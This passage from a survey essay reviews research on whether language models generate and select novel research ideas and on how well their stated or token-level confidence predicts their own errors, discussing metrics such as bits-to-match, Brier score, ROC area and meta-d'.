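Some of the model's apparent originality probably came from the way it wrote its proposals, since the novelty score of its ideas fell even though the methods had not changed. The two groups of reviewers only partly overlapped, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, because the same was true for the human ideas and their novelty score hardly moved.

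These scores are weak evidence about what models can propose now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting a language model. The problem with rating untested ideas applies to better models too. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before the experiments had a moderate negative correlation with those afterwards.

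### How to measure novelty

An easy way to measure novelty is to count the short word sequences in a text that never occur in the training text. This detects copying, but a model can easily put an old idea in new words. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, made a model prefer less expected words. The share of new four-token sequences roughly doubled, but there was no detectable difference in the ideas. Ono Filho also cites a study with more than 8,600 expert annotations, in which about 91% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences were not judged creative. Conversely, an original idea in plain words would score low on this measure.

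Experts can recognise an old idea in new words, but a fluent proposal can impress them too. For example, in *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring building blocks, each a technique or insight, and used several methods to choose sets of three. Claude then wrote up every set as a proposal. Expert raters gave the proposals from randomly chosen sets an average of 3.75, slightly above those from sets Gemini chose (3.68) and not far below those from sets Claude chose (4.03).

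Each method had only ten proposals, so these differences mean little. But after an automated system had run experiments on the proposals and a model had compared the reports, the random sets did clearly worst. As in the study by Si and colleagues, the experiments revealed a weakness that was hard to see in the proposals.

Model judges are cheap enough to compare thousands of ideas, and on some tasks they do well. Artiles and colleagues asked 50 people with relevant expertise to compare finished reports. Their model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between two experts. Novelty seems to be harder for models to judge. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do.

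A judge also needs to see what the model has already written. Ono Filho tried to make a model's unprompted writing less repetitive by inserting a sentence about a new subject every few hundred tokens. The judge read short stretches of the text and gave the model credit for the inserted sentences. When the same sentences were inserted again, the model often repeated its earlier passages word for word. The judge could not see those earlier passages, so it scored the repetition as surprising.

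### Agreement with later papers

Another test is whether a model can propose ideas that researchers publish later. The tests in the previous section require exact findings from after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model is so unlikely to match a research idea exactly that one could sample for years without getting a match. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) estimates the probability of a match by giving the model hints and measuring how much information they contain.

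The model asks multiple-choice questions about the hidden paper, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model has read a summary of the paper and selects the right answer. An answer to which the first model gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer it considered 50% likely costs one bit and an answer it considered 12.5% likely costs three. This continues until the first model submits an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the paper's. If the total cost is $K$ bits, then

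$$P(\text{same idea without hints}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right].$$

This is because, if the model had answered its own questions at random using the probabilities it had assigned, it would have followed the same path with probability $2^{-K}$.

One paper described a shared library of skills for AI agents. The first 12 bits of hints identified the research area. After 48 bits, the model had proposed a common library in which a language model vets each contribution. The model needed another 16 bits to reach the remaining idea, which was to organise the skills by how they relate to one another.

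Across 87 popular papers published between May and September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits to reach a paper's idea. A mixture of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra needed 55.8. Seventy bits correspond to a chance of about one in a billion trillion. This chance is a lower bound, because the model might also reach the idea by other routes. It is also the chance of reaching one particular paper's idea, and even a researcher with excellent ideas would be very unlikely to guess a given colleague's next paper.

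The measure is more useful for comparing models. On an earlier set of papers and with a less strict judge, GLM 5.3 needed 53.4 bits where GLM 5.2 had needed 100.6, although both share the same pretrained model. That 47-bit reduction raises the guaranteed probability by a factor of more than 100 trillion. If the newer version was not trained on more recent text, this is evidence that later training can make specific new ideas far more likely, which bears on the dispute over whether such training adds abilities. But at 53 bits, the idea is still far too unlikely to turn up in practice.

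Scoring ideas by whether they match later papers rewards some that are hardly new. Artiles and colleagues trained two small networks on papers from before 2025 and used them to rank 1.14 million sets of three building blocks. The most successful ranking placed 762 of the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers in its top 10,000, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 had never appeared in an earlier paper. This scoring method also misses good ideas that nobody else has published. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that being able to generate an idea is different from knowing which ideas work.

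### Do models keep having the same ideas?

An idea that every other model would also propose is not very original, even if nobody has published it. The best-known evidence that models repeat one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models to answer each open-ended request 50 times. For a typical request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. If every model gave distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

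Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined some of that evidence and found it weaker than it had seemed. Their analysis contradicted the original paper's main example, that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. They also objected that the original paper measured similarity against answers to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

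How much a model's research ideas vary depends heavily on how one asks for them. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a promising set of three building blocks in 300 separate conversations, the results had as much variety as 56.5 completely different ideas. When Claude produced all 300 in one conversation, where it had access to its earlier choices, the figure rose to 197.9. Random choice gave 250.4. The repetition across separate conversations is not surprising, since the model had no access to its earlier answers, and a person with no memory of the previous 299 requests might repeat themselves too.

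Research ideas may also become less varied as they are developed. Of ten ideas that Claude chose, only two were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. After an automated research system refined and tested them, eight of the ten reports were about interpretability, though ten is a tiny sample.

The CREATE benchmark, by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can find many strong and varied connections between known things. A typical question asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. The model must answer with chains of true facts, such as that two drivers raced for the same team. Links that few people share score higher than common ones, such as living in the same country, and a chain scores only as high as its weakest link.

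The score for a set of chains is

$$s=\sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1} f(u_i)\,\min_{j<i} d(u_i,u_j),$$

where $f(u_i)$ is the quality of chain $u_i$, $d$ is the distance between two chains, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later ones. The first chain counts in full, and each later one earns little if it resembles a chain already counted.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest across 931 questions. Telling models to be creative made almost no difference. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 mini a lot but did little for gpt-oss-120b. The chains from different models were mostly similar. A small fraction of the good chains each came from only one model, and no single model found most of these.

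This is a useful test of association, but it is easier than invention in one respect. The connections are already facts, and the benchmark's scoring rule determines which are good. A researcher who connects two ideas usually has to find out whether the connection leads to anything useful.

### Picking out the good ideas

More variety does not automatically produce better ideas. Ono Filho also inserted subject changes while a model wrote methods for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The model produced three to four times as many distinct, valid methods as it did without the changes, but its best method was no better.

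Models are poor at choosing between untested proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in the scores. They estimate that a researcher would agree with the resulting benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were near chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may be only slightly better than guessing.

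However, it isn't clear that models should aim to agree with experts here. Nobody carried out these proposals, and the results of Si and colleagues suggest that experts' ratings of untested ideas only weakly predict which ones will work. A model that disagreed with the experts could in principle be the better judge.

A better test compares judgements with results. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, did this for 12 scientific tasks in which a computer can score a finished program, such as predicting brain activity or planning a spacecraft's route. Their method takes its name from a psychological theory in which people first produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then use experience to discard the bad ones. It works as follows:

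1. A model shortens the description of the task, so that it reveals little about the problem.
2. Another model reads the short version, searches the scientific literature and proposes an idea inspired by a paper.
3. That model then reads the full description and turns the idea into a program.
4. A trained selector scores the programs and discards the lower half.
5. A computer runs the remaining programs and measures how well they work.

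The short description is there to stop the model from reaching immediately for the usual method. Xu and colleagues measure the effect with a formula from research on human creativity:

$$\text{creativity} = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

Here $p$ reflects how often the same model proposes the same idea, $u$ is how well the idea works when tested, and $v$ is how strongly existing knowledge suggested it would work. Useful but obvious ideas score close to zero, as do surprising ideas that fail.

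Each of five models generated 112 proposals per task. The top 1% of proposals had an average creativity score of 0.530 with the short description and 0.462 with the full one. But two of the three factors in that score reward unfamiliarity, so hiding the problem was always likely to raise it. The usefulness of the best proposals rose only from 0.524 to 0.571, with a standard error of about 0.04 on each figure. This is decent evidence that the ideas were less predictable, but weaker evidence that they were better.

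The selector learned from experience with the same tasks. Xu and colleagues trained it on 40,733 earlier proposals whose results they already knew. The training minimised

$$\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in B}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),$$

where $T$ contains proposals from the best 5%, $B$ is a sample of the others, and $s$ is the selector's score. The sum shrinks as the best proposals score further above the rest. The selector need not rank the mediocre ideas correctly, so long as it does not throw away the excellent ones.

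When the selector discarded half of 5,783 other proposals, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%. Random choice would have kept 50%. Language models that were only prompted to judge the proposals did worse than the selector, even one that saw four similar proposals and their results.

That saves a lot of testing, but only 8.2% of the proposals that remain are among the best, up from 5%. A critic for the daydreaming loop that Gwern proposed would need to be much more selective, and it would rarely have tens of thousands of results on the same problem to learn from.

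Still, the whole method helped where ideas were easy to test. Xu and colleagues added it to an existing search system that uses the model Kimi K3, and results improved on all five tasks they tried. For finding unusual records in tables of data, the score rose from 0.629 to 0.679, compared with 0.491 for the best standard method. The winning program used mathematics from the study of an unusual type of superconductor to combine two measures that often give conflicting results. In Boden's terms, it is a combination of known ideas, and a test confirmed that it works.

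### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers usually decide what to try next after seeing the result of their last experiment, rather than choosing once from a finished list. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or training a model to resist malicious prompts. The model under test designed each experiment in words and interpreted the result. A separate coding agent wrote and ran the code, and it was always Claude Opus 4.8 so that programming skill would not decide the outcome.

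Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same computing limits as the models. They compared each model with the best expert attempt by how much computing each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models seem to be improving faster in how efficiently they reach good results than in how good their best results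 are.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained a structurally new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

The experts invented nothing either. By the same classification, 20% of their submissions followed known recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Success on these tasks evidently depends on choosing well among familiar methods, so a model can outperform experts without showing that it could invent a new method.

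A model must monitor its own work to choose ideas well, and the results on this are mixed. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

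But a model's habits can change when it has more time to think. In one variant, the software made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It then often predicted the result in numbers beforehand and listed what would make it abandon the experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

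Models also rely at least partly on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced this harder version, and with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In almost every run, the model built its own test data, as a sensible researcher would.

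In a forum discussion of TASTE, one of its creators distinguished taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is not. This distinction helps explain why models did well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE. TasteVal gives a model frequent, reliable feedback on a problem someone else chose. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it does not test whether the model can recognise which problem is worth working on.

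### Is selection a kind of invention?

People discard most of their ideas, and evaluating ideas is part of creativity in Boden's account. A system that produces thousands of mostly bad ideas and keeps the one that works could therefore still be inventing, though some would say it is only searching.

Selection can even supply nearly all of the originality. To find what they call alien ideas, Artiles and colleagues had a computer list all 3.35 million possible sets of three building blocks, rather than asking a model for suggestions. One small network scored whether the parts would fit together in a paper, and another scored whether any group of existing researchers was likely to combine them. They kept the 300 sets that best balanced a good fit with a low chance that anyone would think of them, and Claude wrote these up. Experts gave a sample of them the same average rating as Claude's own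 choices, and the full set was about four times as varied. Listing the combinations took no creativity, so whatever originality the ideas have came from the scoring and the writing.

One objection is that selecting ideas from a list cannot add any that are missing from it. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, but none of the expert submissions in TasteVal introduced a new concept either.

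A stronger objection is that the credit may belong to whoever makes the selection. If a program types random letters and a reader picks out a sonnet, the reader deserves the credit. The number of bits needed to make the selection is a rough measure of the selector's share. Picking the one good idea out of 100 takes fewer than seven bits, so much of the credit goes to the generator. Picking it out of a billion trillion takes about 70, so nearly all of the credit goes to the selector. By this measure, the trained selector of Xu and colleagues contributes little. It makes a top proposal 1.64 times as common, which is equivalent to less than one bit, and the computer that runs the programs does most of the selecting.

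Using experimental results to find out what works shouldn't count against a model, since human inventors do the same, but getting help from a person who already knows which idea is promising should. A system that generates ideas, tests them and keeps the best therefore has a good claim to invention of Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds, even if most of its ideas are bad. The claim is much weaker where tests are slow or there is no agreed definition of success, because the model must then judge its ideas before the results are in. On the safety proposals in TASTE, the best model's judgments were right only slightly more often than chance.

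## Do models know how likely they are to be right?

Quiz questions and mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can compare a model's confidence with its record over thousands of attempts. Research proposals are harder to use for this, because nobody can be sure a proposal deserved its rating until someone has done the work. On questions with known answers, current models' confidence helps predict which of their answers are right, although the percentages they state are usually too high. It is harder to show that this confidence comes from self-monitoring rather than from recognising difficult questions.

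### How to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to follow its answer with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage like any other text, and may write "95%" just because people often write that in similar places.

Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If it gives the letter B a probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.8. The correct answer to an open-ended question may have many wordings, which split the probability among them, so researchers often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "true". This method has two limitations. Many companies do not reveal these probabilities, and a model that writes out its reasoning has often named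 its answer before the final line, so it can give the last token a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak.

Researchers can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often its answers agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that this resembles a theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. This method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

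Researchers can train a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. The classifier may detect information that never appears in the model's output. But it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so its success does not show that the model itself uses that information.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A states 70% every time, so it is calibrated but does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. Model B states 95% on its right answers and 85% on its wrong ones. It is overconfident, with an average confidence of 92%, but anyone who notices the pattern can pick out all 30 errors.

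The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. Model A scores $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. Model B scores $0.7\times0.05^2+0.3\times0.85^2\approx0.22$.

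So Model A gets a slightly better Brier score, even though its confidence cannot identify a single error. Model B's confidence is also much easier to correct. If a user reads its 95% as 100% and its 85% as 0%, its Brier score falls to zero, but no relabelling can make Model A's confidence informative.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures only discrimination. Suppose a user accepts only answers above some confidence threshold. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an area of 0.5, the chance level, and Model B has an area of 1.

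### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

A model can have a larger ROC area on one task than on another without being any better at monitoring itself. To see why, imagine that a model has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, assumes that each review produces some internal evidence, a number that tends to be higher for positive reviews. The model answers "positive" if the number is above a boundary. The distance between the averages for positive and negative reviews, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

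$$d' = z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative reviews it labels positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, d′ is about 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence falls from the boundary. On an easy task, most of its right answers come from evidence far from the boundary and its few errors mostly come from evidence just over it, so its confidence separates right answers from errors well. On a hard task, nearly all the evidence is close to the boundary, so its confidence separates them less well. An ideal, unbiased observer that is right 84% of the time has a ROC area of 0.80, but one that is right 69% of the time has an area of only 0.66, even though both use all the evidence they have.

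Meta-d′ corrects for this by working backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the observed ratings do. The ratio meta-d′/d′ compares the information in the ratings with the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all of the information behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that some of it is lost.

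*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied both measures to three models. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a deleted "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

| Task | GPT-5: area | GPT-5: ratio | DeepSeek-V3.2: area | DeepSeek-V3.2: ratio | Mistral Medium: area | Mistral Medium: ratio |
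|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

GPT-5 monitored itself much better on the first task than on the second when measured by ROC area, but equally well on both when measured by the ratio. Its ROC area was higher on the first task just because that task was easier. All nine ratios were clearly below 1, so every model lost some of the information it had, but the best came fairly close to the ideal.

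The ratio has limits too. Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that it is not wholly independent of ability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* adds that meta-d′ applies strictly to tasks with two alternatives. A question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no second alternative from which to calculate d′. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that researchers who apply the formulas anyway calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio then comes out near 1 however good the monitoring is.

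For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

where $H$ here is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is how much of it disappears once the confidence is known. Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1.

### Early results

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering. The answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

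Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results from an Anthropic model with 52 billion weights. Its probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were lettered and it answered with a letter. Larger models were better calibrated, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

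The model then judged whether its own answers were true or false. The answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were right much more often than its answers overall. It judged short answers better when it first saw five of its own attempts at the question, perhaps because disagreement among them suggested that an answer might be wrong.

A third experiment tested something closer to the feeling of knowing that lets a quiz contestant press the buzzer early. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. They then added an extra output and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions the predictions had a ROC area of 0.86. The skill transferred well to arithmetic (0.93), but poorly to grade-school word problems (0.62) and to guessing the last word of a passage (0.61).

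Most of these models had only been pretrained. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed the problem. The reinforcement learning had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence, but that confidence still carried information about how likely the model was to be right.

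### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about newer models. Steyvers and Peters attribute this partly to researchers using different methods, and report that token probabilities consistently distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They also cite a comparison in which models and people were about equally good at making this distinction and both tended to be overconfident. According to Liu and colleagues, people in that research adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, but the models struggled to.

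*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. For four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the area under the ROC curve was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance.

In a later step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model's earlier stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and the same was true of four reasoning models. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the rest still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. So when a model says it is "90% sure", it seems to be partly expressing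 a readiness to stand by the answer, which is separate from the evidence for it.

The scale on which a model reports its confidence also matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

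The models also kept reporting round numbers when the scale's endpoints were not round. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than 58% of every model's reports were multiples of five, and one small model gave numbers well outside the scale on 21% of questions. When the lowest allowed number was 60, the models' reports clustered closer to 100 instead of spreading over the new range.

Even so, these crude ratings were informative. GPT-5.2's ratings had a ROC area of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 0.79. Both are well above what Kumaran found for stated confidence, though Kumaran used different models and questions.

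Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model's meta-d′ and ratio improved. GPT-5.2's ratio, for instance, rose from 0.92 to 0.95. But their questions did not have two alternatives and they calculated d′ from confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection applies to the ratio. Their meta-d′ also depends on cut-offs at 90% and 95% of the scale, which is where the models' most common ratings fall. The finding that models use only a few numbers is therefore better supported than the advice about which scale to use.

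### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, from April 2026, tests more models and more kinds of task. It has 524 items in six areas: learning made-up categories, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing quantities, and deciding when to ask for help. One item asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model has to keep or withdraw it, and to bet or decline to bet that it is right. The main score is

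$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right}).$$

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers, or none of them, scores zero.

The 20 models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32. GPT-5.4 scored 28. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although all its answers on four of the tasks were right.

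The battery measures monitoring and its use together, so a score near zero can mean either that a model has no information about its errors or that it doesn't use that information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1 point, but the confidence it stated in Dai and Wang's tests separated right from wrong answers fairly well. Although the questions were different, a likely explanation is that the model can rate its answers but strongly tends to keep them.

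On the help-seeking task, the model had to choose between answering directly for full credit, taking a hint for half credit and declining for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 took hints on about one item in seven. Some questions were easy, such as the chemical formula for water, so answering directly was often sensible, and doing so at a high rate is weak evidence of poor judgement.

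Accuracy and monitoring are nearly unrelated in the battery's data, with a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and $\Delta$. This contradicts the claim, made from the same battery, that ranking models by accuracy roughly reverses their ranking by monitoring, although Haiku fits that pattern, at 13th in accuracy and second in monitoring. Cacioli, who designed the battery, had also supported the claim with a separate experiment that found a perfect inverse ranking among four small models, but withdrew that result in July 2026. The automatic marking had rejected many correct answers because they came inside longer sentences, and it had penalised the wordiest model most. After correction, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on another.

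Even after the correction, the most accurate of the four models, Gemma 2, had the least informative confidence on the main set of questions. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers raised its accuracy from 63% to 80%, while the same filter raised the accuracy of a basic version of Llama 3 from 48% to 74%.

### Differences between subjects and model families

If self-monitoring were one general skill, a model that had it in one subject should have it in others. The battery seems to show large differences between subjects, but some of these depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points on learning categories and 93 on comparing quantities, but it got only two of the 88 quantity items wrong, so the 93 depends on how it handled those two. GLM-5 scored 59 on social reasoning and zero on factual claims, and the 59 similarly depends on about five errors. This kind of test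 can reveal less about more accurate models because they make fewer errors.

Cacioli tested four small models on thousands of questions, and confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four. In Servajean and Servajean's tests, by contrast, the ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly varied between tasks, though Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Differences in difficulty therefore probably explain some, but not all, of the apparent differences between subjects.

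Training experiments suggest that a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right is partly specific to a subject. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training a model's confidence on a set of difficult exam questions raised its ROC area on similar questions from 0.57 to 0.72. Training on grade-school mathematics or trivia raised it only to 0.59. Training on all three together carried over better to medical questions, where the ROC area rose from 0.67 to 0.75, but hardly at all to legal ones.

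Both Steyvers and Peters and Liu et al. report that larger models have generally been better at monitoring, but this does not always hold. On the battery's factual claims, $\Delta$ rose with size among the three GPT-5.4 models, fell among three Qwen models and stayed flat for Gemma. The largest Qwen model was specialized for programming, so the Qwen models differed in more than size. More reasoning does not always improve monitoring either. Liu et al. cite a study, limited to tasks with digits, in which long written reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence a worse indicator of which answers were wrong.

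### Does confidence only reflect how hard a question looks?

Models could produce all of these results without self-monitoring if they have merely learned which questions are generally hard. Suppose that half the questions in a test look easy and half look hard, and that a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. An outsider who knew this record could state 95% confidence for every easy question and 45% for every hard one, without looking at the model's answers. The outsider would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.15 and a ROC area of 0.80. These scores are about as good as those for Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence in its own answers.

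The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ corrects for how hard a task is overall, but not for a mixture of easy and hard questions within it.

Kadavath and colleagues recognised this and tested it on two models with the same design and similar ability but different pretraining text, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. If the models were only judging difficulty, each should have been equally confident on both groups of questions. The first model's average confidence was 46% on the questions that only it could answer and 41% on those that only the other could. For the second model, the averages were 48% and 41%. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected which questions that model could answer, but differences of five and seven points are small.

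Training each model to predict the other's record gave mixed results. The second model predicted its own record slightly better than the first model predicted it, with ROC areas of 0.87 and 0.85. The two models predicted the first model's record equally well.

Another of their findings fits either explanation. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state had established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and a 78% chance when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Anyone could see that the article made the question easy, so the model could have raised its estimate with or without self-knowledge.

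In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models simple pictures and asked, for example, which of two patches had the higher contrast. To hold difficulty fixed, they made many pictures at each level of contrast, varying only irrelevant details such as the random noise. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, a larger gap meant that the answer was more likely to be right, even among pictures with the same contrast.

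They also found that as the difference in contrast grew, the model's confidence rose on its right answers but fell on its wrong ones, as signal detection theory predicts. Under that theory, an error on an easy picture should happen only when the evidence lands just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so confidence should be low. A model that merely recognised easy pictures would be more confident on all of them, including the ones it got wrong. The pattern appeared in all four models they tested on simple decisions of this kind, but not in complex visual reasoning.

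This is the best evidence here that confidence reflects more than the general difficulty of a question. It does not establish privileged access, because the random noise may have made some pictures misleading to any viewer. A second model shown the same pictures might then have had low confidence on the same ones.

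## Do models act on their own doubts?

Confidence that predicts errors is useful only if it changes what happens next. A model that gives its answer a 30% chance of being right could check it, try another method, request missing information or answer "I don't know". Models often do none of these things, even when an outside program can use the same confidence to get better results from them.

### Letting a program decide when to retry

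Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chances on each of 100 problems. Before starting a problem, a model rated its feeling of knowing from 0 to 1, under instructions not to calculate anything. After answering, it rated its confidence in the answer. Both ratings tended to be higher when the answer was right.

If the models acted on these ratings, they should have reasoned longest about the problems they were least sure of, but they did not do so consistently. Several models with downloadable weights wrote more on problems where they had rated themselves confident. Claude models often wrote less on such problems, so the paper's title is not entirely accurate for them. Length is also a crude measure of control, because an easy problem can require a long calculation.

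Cao and colleagues then built a harness that makes the decision for the model:

1. The model rates its feeling of knowing.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems with known answers, uses the two ratings to decide whether to stop or retry.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working, which might lead it into the same mistake.
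5. If there were several attempts, a separate judge picks one without seeing the ratings.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It used 2.4 attempts per problem on average, and the cost rose from 29 to 78 cents.

Much of that gain probably comes from having several attempts to choose from. When Sonnet made four attempts at every problem and a model then combined them, accuracy reached 53.7% without any ratings, though this cost $1.42 per problem. In a more direct comparison that Cao and colleagues ran on 100 problems, the harness got 47.0% right, and a version that made as many retries but chose them at random got 45.7%. The margin of error was about ten points, so that difference could easily be chance.

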